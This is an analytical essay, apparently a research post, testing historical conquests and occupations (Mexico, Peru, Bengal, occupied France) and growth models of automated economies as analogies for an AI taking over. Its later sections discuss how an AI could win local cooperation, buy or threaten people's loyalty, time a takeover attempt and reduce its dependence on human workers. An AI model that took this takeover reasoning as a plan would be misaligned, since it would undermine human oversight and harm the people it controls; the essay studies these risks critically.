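The essay is wrong that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but he failed to take Aden in 1513 and secured Hormuz only in 1515. Without Aden, the Portuguese could not close the Red Sea, and a good deal of the spice trade was moving through it again by mid-century. In Peru, the Spanish entered the Inca capital a year after seizing Atahualpa, but they did so on Pizarro's third expedition along that coast since 1524. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572, and the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697.

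The essay also says that the Spanish betrayed their allies after the victory. Many allies did lose out, but the Tlaxcalans, the most important of them, kept a favoured status under Spanish rule. Much of the evidence for Cortés's cunning comes from his own letters to his king, which he wrote to excuse an illegal expedition. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, observes that Spanish accounts recast an exploitative project as a just war. Spanish writers also had an obvious motive to make Cortés look masterful.

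Kokotajlo rejects the charge of cherry-picking because three men from one small region conquered three different places within a generation. He hadn't heard of Albuquerque when he predicted that a third case would exist, and he found him in about twenty minutes. That is some evidence, but anyone who searches for successful conquerors will find some. When an audience member asked about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, and pointed out that there were no other great American empires for them to fail against. A more instructive failure was that of Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520. In 1528 he marched into Florida with about 300 men, and four members of the expedition survived. He had the same kind of weapons as Cortés and plenty of experience, but he found no rich state to capture and no large allies. A small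 force can apparently take over a big, centralised society more easily than a scattered one, which would make industrial economies more vulnerable.

### Disease and allies

Many readers objected that the conquistadors won because of epidemics. The timing in Mexico counts against the simple version of this objection. Smallpox arrived in 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés and reached the capital that autumn, after he had captured one emperor and fled the city. Kokotajlo adds that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, that the defenders still fought hard in 1521, and that disease played no part in the Portuguese conquests.

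He also argued that the objection would fail even if the population had fallen by 90%. The Spanish would then have defeated a society 1,000 times their size instead of 10,000 times, which is still astonishing. A critic answered that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than 90%. The critic is right about chains of command, but the native population of Mexico had not yet fallen by 90% when the Spanish conquered it. That took about a century, through several epidemics and under Spanish rule.

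Disease mattered more in Peru. An epidemic, probably smallpox, seems to have killed the previous emperor in the 1520s, and the civil war that Pizarro found was between two of that emperor's sons. Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption" for a while, then removed the limit after reading the histories, but he should probably have kept it for Peru.

The allies are a bigger problem for the idea that a tiny army defeated an empire. By Kokotajlo's own count, they made up 98% of Cortés's force. One participant in the discussion of the talk, citing the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, stressed that the indigenous peoples of Mexico were already one another's enemies and were looking for allies themselves. A Tlaxcalan might have described the war as a Tlaxcalan victory with some foreign help. Kokotajlo can accept all this, since he thinks an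 AI would win the same way. He finds it hard to explain why the Spanish, who were fighting among themselves, ended up in control, and why no ambitious local ruler used them and then discarded them.

The Spanish must have succeeded partly because nobody in Mexico could reach their home. Kokotajlo says the conquests were more or less complete before much support came from Spain or Portugal, but concedes that claiming to represent a great king may have been what first gained Cortés and Pizarro entry. Ships also kept bringing men, horses and gunpowder, and later settlers and royal officials, so more Spaniards would have come even if the Tlaxcalans had killed all those in Mexico in 1522.

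The conquerors' own kings could also dismiss them and take control of the territory they had won. Cortés lost the government of Mexico within a few years of overthrowing its emperor, and a viceroy arrived in 1535. Albuquerque's rivals had him replaced in 1515.

### Did conquest come before growth?

Kokotajlo later used the same history to argue that people could lose control to AI before economic growth speeds up. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be growing at about the rate it had for centuries. The faster growth of the Industrial Revolution came too late to serve as a warning.

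Christiano objected that Europe was already growing unusually fast. On the figures he used, the population of the United Kingdom rose from 2 million in the year 1000 to 3.9 million in 1500, or about 0.14% a year. At that rate, a population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, whereas common estimates imply that the world's population grew roughly 50-fold. After 1500, British growth sped up to 0.39% a year. So an observer watching the leading region rather than the whole world would have seen that something unusual was happening. Kokotajlo replied that this made the history weaker support for his view than he had thought.

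The objection works against the date of 1700, but it does less to explain the conquest of Mexico in 1521. The conquerors came from Spain, whose population, in the same figures, grew by only 0.11% a year before 1500 and 0.13% a year in the two centuries after, so nobody could have predicted the conquest from those growth rates.

### A company acquires Bengal

The English East India Company is a better match for an AI working through business, because it was a firm with shareholders and it gained control of money in Bengal. It had traded there for about a century before it ruled anything. In 1756 Bengal's new ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it with help from the Royal Navy, then conspired against Siraj ud-Daulah with Bengal's leading bankers and Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders.

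At the battle of Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, two-thirds of them Indian. His enemy had perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar and others kept most of them out of the fighting. The Company made Mir Jafar ruler, and his payments in return included £234,000 to Clive personally.

Even so, the Company did not yet control Bengal's taxes. It replaced Mir Jafar in 1760, fell out with his successor, and had to win a harder battle at Buxar in 1764. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor, still the nominal overlord, granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and neighbouring provinces with a population of at least 20 million. The Company had far too few staff to do that, so it left the work to Indian deputies and the existing tax officials until 1772, fifteen years after Plassey.

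The taxes then paid for more Indian soldiers, who conquered more territory, which yielded more taxes. This is the compounding that Kokotajlo describes, with local people supplying nearly all the labour and most of the army. The Bengalis did not benefit, and the Company kept demanding revenue through the famine of 1769–70, in which between one million and ten million people died.

The Company also remained subject to control at home. It ran so short of cash in 1772 that it asked the British government for a loan, and Parliament attached conditions. Further laws reduced its independence until the Crown took over in 1858. For decades, Parliament could discipline the Company's directors much more easily than anyone in Bengal could, because the directors lived in London, within reach of British courts.

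In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) imagines AI companies in a similar position. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give them special rules. The companies buy up much of the energy and logistics industries, become part of the security state, and eventually can cut whole countries off from essential services. Humans are in charge in this scenario, which Carvalho regards as a tail risk. He sees the closest precedent in what colonialism did to indigenous societies, and he thinks total output could shrink dramatically even while the AI's owners grew more powerful.

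### Occupied France

None of these societies had steelworks or railways. The German occupation of western Europe is the best-documented case of an outsider taking command of an industrial economy. Germany attacked on 10 May 1940 with about three million soldiers, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

The armistice left a French government in place, soon based at Vichy, and required French officials in the occupied north to carry out German regulations. Ministries, prefects, courts and police kept working. In 1942 Germany had roughly 3,000 police in the occupied zone, while the French state had about 100,000. The German army backed the German police, but French clerks did most of the paperwork, and French police made many of the arrests, including those of Jews whom Germany then deported and murdered.

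Germany could easily extract money from occupied France. It charged France 20 million marks a day for the costs of the occupation, far more than the troops needed, at an exchange rate that made French goods very cheap for German buyers. It also used clearing accounts, which Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War*, trace to German trade agreements of the 1930s. If a French firm sold Germany a lorry for 100,000 francs, the French authorities paid the firm in newly created francs, and Germany recorded a debt to France in marks that France couldn't spend. The new francs pushed up prices, so the cost fell on everyone else who held francs.

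Each firm therefore had a reason to accept German orders even though the country as a whole was losing by them, and refusing was risky. From August 1940 Vichy set up committees to run each industry, and a central office rationed raw materials under German supervision. Factories that took German orders got coal and metal. A factory that refused might have to close, and the occupiers could then take its machines or send its workers to Germany. When Germany began drafting French workers in large numbers, German orders also helped firms keep their workers. In September 1943 Albert Speer agreed with the French minister Jean Bichelonne to exempt workers in factories producing for Germany from the draft.

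Scherner and White report that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, and that half the French workforce was serving the German war effort by 1943. Money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. Denmark delivered only about a tenth of its production. Scherner and White attribute this to politics, since Denmark was almost as developed.

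Economic historians estimate that France's payments were somewhat more than a third of its total output in 1941 and 1942, and about half in 1943. Output fell from about 30% below its 1938 level in 1941 to about 40% below it in 1943.

Germany's take = share of output taken × output remaining

1941: 37% × 70% = 26% of prewar output

1943: 50% × 60% = 30% of prewar output

So Germany had to squeeze France much harder to get slightly more. With a similar amount in 1942, the three years together brought it about four-fifths of what France had produced in a single year of peace. (Part of this paid for the occupying troops, though Scherner and White cite research showing that a considerable share went to the war in the east.)

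Output fell because the British blockade cut off imports, coal was short, people were hungry, and more than a million French prisoners of war were in German camps. Official figures also omit hidden production, which in the Netherlands came to about 20–25% of farm output. Dutch industry even boomed for the first few years of the occupation, because German orders ended a long slump.

### Did resistance make it unprofitable?

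*Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) argues that ruthless invaders can profit from ruling an industrial society even when its people hate them, and that development makes exploitation easier. A subsistence farmer can hide from a tax collector and still eat, but a machinist in Paris needs wages, a ration card, coal and a train to work, so whoever controls those things can put pressure on him without sending a soldier. Industrial societies also have more worth taking, and their managers have more to lose. Liberman conservatively estimated that a conquered country was worth about half as much economically as a willing ally.

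He allows that conquest may not pay if the occupier is unwilling to be brutal or cares more about strategy than profit, if the territory is too poor, or if the occupation is too short for investment to pay off. The French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, was a test of the first condition. When troops marched in during January 1923 to collect reparations, miners, railwaymen and officials refused to work for them, and the German government supported the strikers by printing money. The occupiers got little coal for months, but the refusal worked only while the government could support the strikers. The printing helped destroy the currency, and in September the government gave up. The mine owners then agreed to deliver coal.

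Workers in occupied France could not strike for long. In May and June 1941 about 100,000 miners in the north stopped work, mainly over food and pay. Germany lost around half a million tonnes of coal, about 1% of French annual production. It deported more than 200 miners, and the rest went back after less than two weeks, with some extra food. Sabotage could be more effective when the owner helped, but this was rare. In 1943 a British agent persuaded the Peugeot family to let saboteurs into their factory at Sochaux, partly to spare the town another air raid, and the explosions stopped important work there for months. Armed resistance grew quickly after the labour draft drove young men into hiding, but it became a serious military problem for Germany only around the time the Allies landed in 1944.

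Danchev, in *Vassals can be good for you*, found Liberman disquietingly sure of himself and asked whether conquest paid in Bosnia, Chechnya or Gaza. His question is a fair warning against applying Liberman's argument everywhere. But those places had few large factories for an occupier to exploit, and their people had weapons and years of practice in using them. Liberman's claim concerns industrialized places like Belgium, which have most of the factories an AI would want.

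Output need not fall under occupation. Japan built much heavy industry in Korea and Manchuria, and although the Soviet Union stripped eastern Germany of machinery, output there then grew for years. Both powers expected to stay. Nazi Germany was fighting for survival and took what it could immediately from the countries it occupied. An AI that expected its makers to switch it off next month would have a similar incentive to extract what it could, while a secure one would have good reason to invest.

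### How the cases compare

| | Initial force | Local cooperation | Time to effective control | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | About 500 soldiers | Allies were 98% of the army, and local lords kept collecting tribute | 28 months for the capital, generations for some regions | Fell with the population |
| Peru | 168 soldiers | Puppet emperors and rival Inca factions | One year for the capital, 40 for the last stronghold | Fell with the population |
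| Indian Ocean ports | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Local allies and garrison troops | About nine years, and never complete | No clear change |
| Bengal | About 3,000 soldiers | Bankers, commanders, tax officials and most of the troops | Eight years to gain the revenue, 15 to manage its collection | Collapsed in the famine; later trend disputed |
| France | About 3 million soldiers | The government, the police and most large firms | Six weeks to the armistice, some months for industry | About 40% below prewar by 1943 |

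None of these cases combines a small force, quick control and rising output, all of which foom requires. The small forces took years to gain reliable control of anything larger than a capital city. Only Germany, in France, commanded an industrial economy within months, and it had first destroyed the French army with a larger one. France is therefore good evidence about the third step of the takeover claim, turning existing industry to new purposes. It is poor evidence about the second step, because an AI in a data centre does not have an army of three million soldiers. France would be a much closer match if a government had already given the AI an army, as in *AI 2027*.

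All five invaders depended on local cooperation, and an AI would have advantages in securing it. Cortés needed two interpreters in a chain to talk to the emperor, and the Company took fifteen years to learn to run a tax office. An AI would speak every language from the start and could supervise every tax office at once. It could pay people in sound money, so it would need threats less than Germany did. It could also copy itself, while Cortés had to wait for reinforcements to arrive by ship. It might be less divided than the conquistadors, although they succeeded even while trying to arrest one another.

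An AI would lack the conquistadors' experience, and Kokotajlo only suggests that greater intelligence might make up for that. Its victims would also be less surprised than Atahualpa was, because people have argued about AI takeover for decades. But arguing about a takeover prepares people much less than having seen one.

The greatest difference is that Cortés and the British in Bengal had home countries their opponents could not reach, whereas an AI would be within reach of the people it was trying to rule. That vulnerability should count heavily against an early attempt. It counts for less once the AI controls the supplies people live on, as Germany did in France. Armies from outside ended that occupation, not a French refusal to work, and an AI that had taken over every major power would face no such army.

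## How fast could an automated economy grow without any analogy?

Wartime governments and conquerors needed workers and could not manufacture them. No past economy has had factories that made their own workers, so past growth rates are not a safe guide to how fast such an economy could grow. But governments record what each industry makes and how much machinery it uses, and economists can use these records to calculate how long the machinery would take to reproduce itself.

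### An economy with one product

Imagine an economy that makes only one thing, a machine that can do any job, including building more machines like it. Its speed depends on how much of the output its owners reinvest, how many machines it takes to produce that output, and how fast the machines wear out:

growth rate = (share of output reinvested ÷ capital per unit of yearly output) − depreciation

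doubling time = 0.69 ÷ growth rate

Capital here means the stock of machines, and depreciation is the fraction of the stock that wears out each year. (The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, for growth that compounds continuously.)

Suppose, for illustration, that it takes $1.20 of machines to produce $1 of machines a year, and that 8% of machines wear out annually. If the owners reinvest everything, the growth rate is 1 ÷ 1.2 − 0.08, or about 0.75 a year, and output doubles in 11 months. If they reinvest half, the rate falls to 0.34 and output doubles in 25 months. Halving reinvestment more than doubles the doubling time because the owners have to replace worn-out machines before they can add any.

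Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). Even if people stopped consuming, today's economies couldn't grow like this, because nobody would be available to run the extra machines, so the formula becomes relevant only when machines can do the work.

New machines also take time to build and install. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer series on the same subject, works through a one-product economy in which output becomes usable capital only after a delay. The growth rate then appears on both sides of the equation:

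growth rate = yearly output per unit of capital × e^(−growth rate × delay)

Ignoring wear, the invented economy would double in 10 months with no delay and in about 14 months with a six-month delay. Delays matter more as the machines get better. If the machines were twice as productive, the doubling time would fall from 10 months to 5 with no delay, but only from about 14 months to about 8 with the six-month delay.

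### How input-output tables give a growth rate

A real economy makes thousands of products that depend on one another. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output table, which records what each industry buys from the others to make its product. The entry for aluminium, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of metal. Leontief used such tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then adopted the method to study how quickly industry could mobilise again.

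The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it put everything it made back into production. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* describes a version in which each activity uses up some goods in one period and yields others in the next. If the economy makes every good it uses and can't make anything from nothing, there is a maximum factor by which all its activities can grow together each period.

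Binder's version separates the goods that production uses up from the machines and buildings that last for years. Written as an equation between matrices, which are tables of numbers, it is:

(I − A − D) x = g K x

- x lists the yearly output of every industry.
- A records how much of each product an industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car.
- D records how much of each product goes to replacing worn-out capital, again per dollar of output.
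- K records the stock of each capital good that an industry needs per dollar of yearly output, such as the machine tools in a car plant.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged.
- g is the growth rate.

The left side is the amount of each product left over after the economy uses what it needs to keep running. The right side is the new capital required for every industry to grow at rate g. Only one mix of industries satisfies every line without negative output, and its g is the maximum growth rate. With a single industry, the equation reduces to the earlier formula with full reinvestment.

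A small example shows what the matrices do. Suppose an economy has only a machine industry and an electricity industry, and nothing wears out. Making $1 of machines takes 20 cents of electricity. For every dollar of yearly output, the machine industry needs 50 cents' worth of machines, and the electricity industry needs $5 worth. To make $100 of machines a year, the economy needs $50 of machines in its factories, plus $100 of machines in its power stations to generate the $20 of electricity the factories use. That $150 stock yields $100 of new machines a year, which is a growth rate of 0.67 a year and a doubling time of about 12½ months. Halving the machinery that the factories need would cut the doubling time to about 10 months, while halving what the power stations need instead would cut it to about 8.

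### What Binder found

Binder applied this method to American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and assumed that robots and computers did all the work using the production methods of that year. Physical output doubled in roughly a year. With construction delays it still doubled in well under two years. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the costs one at a time. Its growth rates correspond to these doubling times:

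| | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 months | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 16 months | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 19 months | 14 months |
| People consume a large share of output | 36 months | 26 months |

Each row includes the factors that slow growth in the rows above it. The delays average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The last row uses a standard model of saving to set consumption, and this consumption slows growth more than all the physical factors combined.

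The cost of robots makes surprisingly little difference. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour. Working nearly all the time, it would earn about $260,000 a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The cost of computing is much less certain, because it depends on how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years at today's hours, before counting any of the other costs. That is reassuring for the forecast, but a tenfold increase covers only part of the plausible range. In the discussion under that part, Binder agreed that computing costs 1,000 times higher could be a strong drag on growth, though probably not for long.

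The result isn't specific to the United States. A coarser calculation for other rich countries gave doubling times from about one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany. Growth may even be faster than these estimates, since managers in 2017 chose methods that suited expensive human workers. A steel mill in 1947 employed far more people than a modern one but tied up less machinery for each ton of steel, which would be an advantage if labour were nearly free. Binder combined old methods with new ones, dropped things like offices that exist only for people, and got doubling times of four to eight months. Those figures are less certain because they depend on judgements about which products from 1947 are comparable with today's.

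All these figures measure physical output rather than GDP. When machines make nearly everything, prices will change so much that a dollar total would be a poor measure of how many tanks or houses the economy can produce.

### Getting there from today's economy

An economy growing at the maximum rate would produce a very different mix of goods and services from America's. Machinery would rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. Most of what Americans produce now, such as restaurant meals and haircuts, can't be used to build factories.

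Binder therefore modelled a transition in which a planner gradually shifts production toward the goods that allow faster growth, using a simpler table of 71 industries. Electricity took about four years to double, and about two more to double again. Electricity grew slowly because power stations need a lot of capital, as in the two-industry example, and because it is already a large industry. Machinery and metals could double within months because they started small. Running every plant around the clock shortened electricity's first doubling to about two and a half years, but adding realistic construction delays brought it back to about four.

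So the one-year doubling time applies only after the economy has spent several years rebuilding itself, and the rebuilding begins only once AI can do all the necessary work. During the rebuilding, investors would compete for machine tools and builders, the prices of physical goods would rise, and factories might well employ more people. Annual robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

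Unlike the model's planner, real investors don't know which industries will matter most, and they make mistakes, as the War Production Board did with its tank tracks. On the other hand, the model starts from the economy of 2017 and leaves out any robots and power stations that people build before full automation arrives.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

*The industrial explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, divides such an explosion into stages of AI-directed human labour, robot factories and nanotechnology. The first stage begins before robots can replace people.

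Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction of the kind Shulman describes would make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Former office workers moving into manual jobs could double output again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to 10. A shorter version suggests this increase could happen within a few years.

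That seems too high. Their figure for firms comes from comparing the best firms with the average. But Binder cites data showing that in a typical manufacturing industry, a plant near the top produces only about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and research suggesting that better management and similar improvements could close about a third of that gap. Ten times the physical output would also take much more steel and electricity, and in Binder's model, doubling the electricity supply takes four years even with robots doing all the work. Better instructions from AI could still make factories much more productive, but they would be far from enough for a tenfold rise in a few years.

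Once robots can build and run factories without people, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first. One of their estimates is based on American manufacturers, which each year add value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment. That gives a doubling time of two years, which they shorten because robots could work at night and AI would manage them better. They credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting this approach, so its agreement with Binder's result is weaker confirmation than it looks.

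They also estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months. But today's price depends on makers being able to spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years, and a robot population that doubled in five months would need new factories within weeks. After adjusting for this and for cheaper design work by AI, they again estimate about a year or less.

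Growth could then speed up as the robots got cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from past cost reductions in other industries that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it took three, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months, so the robots would multiply about 500-fold in a little over five years. If it took only one, the same increase would take about two years. This acceleration affects the forecast more than whether the first doubling takes 10 months or 14.

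The last stage would involve very small machines, because small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar note that, in good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and they conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison shows that physics allows something with a brain to reproduce that quickly. But these animals can't do industrial work such as making steel beams, and nobody has designed a machine that could do such work and also reproduce as fast as they do.

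### Tasks that only people can do

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder argues that they can be right only if AI never fully automates production, so their growth forecast depends on a forecast about technology. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the economic arguments in more detail. It defines growth as "explosive" if world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year. At 30% a year, output would double in about two years and eight months.

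Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument for explosive growth is that a larger workforce also produces more ideas. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it can roughly double its output by doing the same things twice. But some of those workers are researchers, whose discoveries everyone can use, so output should more than double. In the past, richer countries couldn't simply turn their wealth into more people. If they could turn it into more AI workers, each increase in output could be invested to produce a larger one. Using an estimate of how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still accelerate if doubling the machines and AI workers raised output by only 60%.

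They also consider an economy that makes no new discoveries. If the computing for one AI worker costs about $15,000, reinvesting a fifth of output would be enough for explosive growth. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing as they assume, explosive growth looks unlikely at the prices they use.

The usual objection is that a few tasks which AI can't do will hold back everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much output could rise anyway, if AI did unlimited amounts of every other task and people moved into the ones that were left:

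increase in output = f^((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

Here f is the share of tasks that only people can do, and ρ is a negative number that measures how badly one task substitutes for another. With f at 10% and ρ at −1, output could rise 100-fold. With f at 25% and ρ at −2, which they consider pessimistic, it could still rise eightfold. In Binder's simpler version of the argument, if people must still do one task in 20, they can support an economy 20 times as large. The formula gives the same result when tasks can't substitute for one another at all.

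The argument is sound, but it assumes that people can switch to the remaining tasks. If those tasks are repairing lithography machines or grinding precision gears, most former office workers won't be able to do them without long training. The argument also gives only the size of the eventual increase, not how long it would take. An eightfold rise is explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition if it takes less than eight years, but over 80 years it would be unremarkable. If an economy had grown 20-fold but still needed people for one task in 20, those people could stop it.

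### Energy and raw materials

Energy is the tightest physical limit in Binder's calculations. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the fact that a power supply can't grow faster than it replaces the energy and equipment used to build it. After Binder removes the capital that exists only for human workers, today's mix of fuels would allow a maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year, or doubling in about seven months. An economy that ran entirely on electricity from today's solar panels could grow at only 0.48 a year, or doubling in about 17 months.

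Binder then considers better designs. Manufacturers build solar panels to last about 25 years, so much of their weight protects them from the weather. In an economy that doubled every few months, panels that lasted a year would be good enough. Binder's design combines very thin, short-lived panels with storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, and could generate as much energy as it took to build in about 10 days. Counting the factories and construction delays, Binder estimates that the power system could double in about 16 days. This is good evidence that physics permits very fast growth in energy. But because the solar cells aren't yet in large-scale production and the design allows for decades of engineering progress, it is weak evidence that anyone could achieve such growth soon after AI takes over the factories.

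Minerals seem less likely to limit growth. Mining accounts for only about 1% of American output, so even large cost increases have little effect overall. Copper is one of the harder cases, because the average ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% now. If the economy grew tenfold, miners would be working ore with about 0.15% copper and would need roughly three times as much equipment per ton of metal. Yet in Binder's model, making copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines ten times as capital-intensive lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77. Aluminium could also replace copper in most wiring.

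Building the capital for an economy four times today's size, however, would largely use up the world's recoverable oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to solar or nuclear power at the costs expected in 2030 would bring the doubling time to about a year and a half, not counting construction delays. One reader objected that Binder's solar figure included only four hours of battery storage, far too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed.

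The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises the broader objection that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. That may be true, but the economy would have to double about five times to grow that much, and an AI could become overwhelmingly strong before the limit stopped growth. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point about physical limits. By their figures, energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

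A better objection is that the tables are too coarse. They group products into industries and count them in dollars, so a large category can hide a scarce component. Another reader suggested that advanced computer chips might be the bottleneck, since the chip industry is extremely complicated and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but conceded that a larger sector could hide a shortage. Precision gears, which Denain and Rivière found to be scarce, are one example. Spending more on robots would eventually produce more gears, but input-output tables don't show how long that would take.

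### Would governments allow it?

Binder doubts that regulation could stop an industrial explosion altogether. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to the next one. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They cite England, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers still got machines, blueprints and workers out from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s.

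These arguments are about whether fast growth will happen eventually. Binder treats a delay of a few years as negligible, because nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But such a delay matters a great deal to the claim that an AI could take over within a year or two of becoming capable enough. A law that delayed robot factories for five years might not stop the industrial explosion, but it could give people five years to discover that the AI was working against them.

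Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and rate each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to block it. They still give explosive growth only about a 50% chance this century, even if AI can do nearly all human work by then. Several unlikely obstacles can add up to a serious one, and Erdil and Besiroglu are also wary of applying economic models to conditions no economy has experienced.

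The largest assumption in Binder's calculation is that robots can do every necessary job. Binder argues that an AI able to do all office work, including engineering and animation, would understand the physical world well enough to control machinery. Human operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so hardware can already do skilled work when somebody competent controls it. People have also farmed and welded with artificial hands made of two hooks with no sense of touch. These examples make capable robots much more plausible, but they don't show that robots could run a whole supply chain without help. In August 2026, Binder thought AI systems were still not close to doing all human work.

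Vasco Grilo shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, and commented that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. His comment is fair. The analyses remove one reason for dismissing the idea, that economies have never grown that fast, but the doubling time depends on the assumption that machines can do the work, which production data from 2017 can't test.

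### From growth to control

A sector can double every year and remain unimportant for a long time. Suppose robot factories start at 0.1% of an economy that otherwise stays the same size. To match it, they must grow 1,000-fold, which takes about ten doublings:

time to match = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ starting share)

| Starting share | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months | Doubling every month |
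|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 years | 5 years | 10 months |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 7 months |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 20 months | 3.3 months |
| 25% | 2 years | 1 year | 2 months |

To get from 0.1% to parity within two years, the sector would have to double about every 10 weeks, or about every five weeks to get there within one year. Even Binder's most optimistic figures for existing methods imply slower growth than that. Davidson and Hadshar's last stage would be fast enough, but it depends on technology that nobody has yet.

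The automated sector could also meet the deadline by starting larger. A sector that doubled every year could match a static economy in two years if it started at a quarter of that economy's size, or in one year if it started at half. Nobody could build that much from scratch in time, so the AI would have to redirect existing factories. The argument would then depend again on the analogies with car plants and wartime governments.

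An AI might not need to match the whole economy, though. Most countries spend only a few per cent of their output on their armed forces. A robot sector that began at 0.1% of output and doubled yearly would reach about 3% in five years. If it made only weapons, it could then produce them as fast as many armies buy them. But the armies would still have their stockpiles, and they would have had five years to respond.

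The rest of the economy would probably grow too. If everyone can build robot factories and the factories all double at the same rate, each owner's share stays the same however fast the total grows. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how acceleration could change this. If larger economies grow faster because they can fund more research and more AI workers, a small lead widens without any fighting. Suppose two isolated economies start at 60 and 40, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its size. If the larger one starts growing at 10% a year, after nine years they will be at 600 and 100, and the leader's share will have risen from 60% to 86%.

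Trade and copying would both make it harder for the United States to outgrow the rest of the world. It produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Forethought thinks that a lead in AI might lift America's share above half, but that other countries would still catch up by copying its technology unless America made a large, coordinated effort to stop them. American companies would have strong reasons not to cooperate with that effort. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are abroad, so an AI company could make a lot of money by, for example, telling German workers how to build robots in German factories.

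An AI trying to take over would face the same problem if people elsewhere had robot factories that it did not control. The problem would be smaller if the AI ran the factories on both sides, as the AIs do in *AI 2027* after their treaty, because faster growth would then add to its strength everywhere.

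## How long would an AI still depend on people?

Robot factories add to an AI's strength only while they keep running. If the AI needs people to mine the ore, repair the machines and run the electricity grid, those people can refuse to work, do the work badly or switch the AI off. The growth calculations are based on machines doing all these jobs. Until machines can do them, an AI in charge of an economy is in roughly the same position as the Germans occupying France, who gave the orders but needed French workers to carry them out.

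### Tens of millions of people, a few thousand, or none

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, asks what would happen if every human suddenly died. An AI population would be self-sufficient if it could then keep copying itself indefinitely. It would need robots to maintain the power supply, mine quartz and make chips, and it would have to find new materials when the old ones ran short.

Long before that, an AI might direct people who do nearly all the physical work, like the workers with headsets in Shulman's account. A walkout would then stop almost everything. Later, millions of robots might do most of the work, while a few thousand people handled whatever the robots couldn't. A walkout could still stop the AI, but the AI would have far fewer people to keep happy. With $10 billion a year to spend on loyalty, it could give 20 million people $500 each, or a thousand people $10 million each.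 It could also threaten a thousand people much more easily than 20 million.

In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures dependence by how much an industry's output would fall if all the people left. In every major industry the loss has always been 100%. Even a modern combine harvester doesn't run a farm by itself. An industry reaches what Cotra calls "adequacy" when the loss first drops below 100%. At "parity", losing the AIs would do more damage than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, because they would only get in the way.

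An AI that had just become adequate at everything it needed to do could survive a general strike, but it might lose 95% of its output. Human leverage would therefore shrink gradually rather than disappear on the day the AI became self-sufficient.

Cotra expects AI research to pass these thresholds first, reaching adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting AIs could probably learn mining and chipmaking from very little data, so automating production would then mainly require building and deploying enough robots. There is much less agreement on how long that would take.

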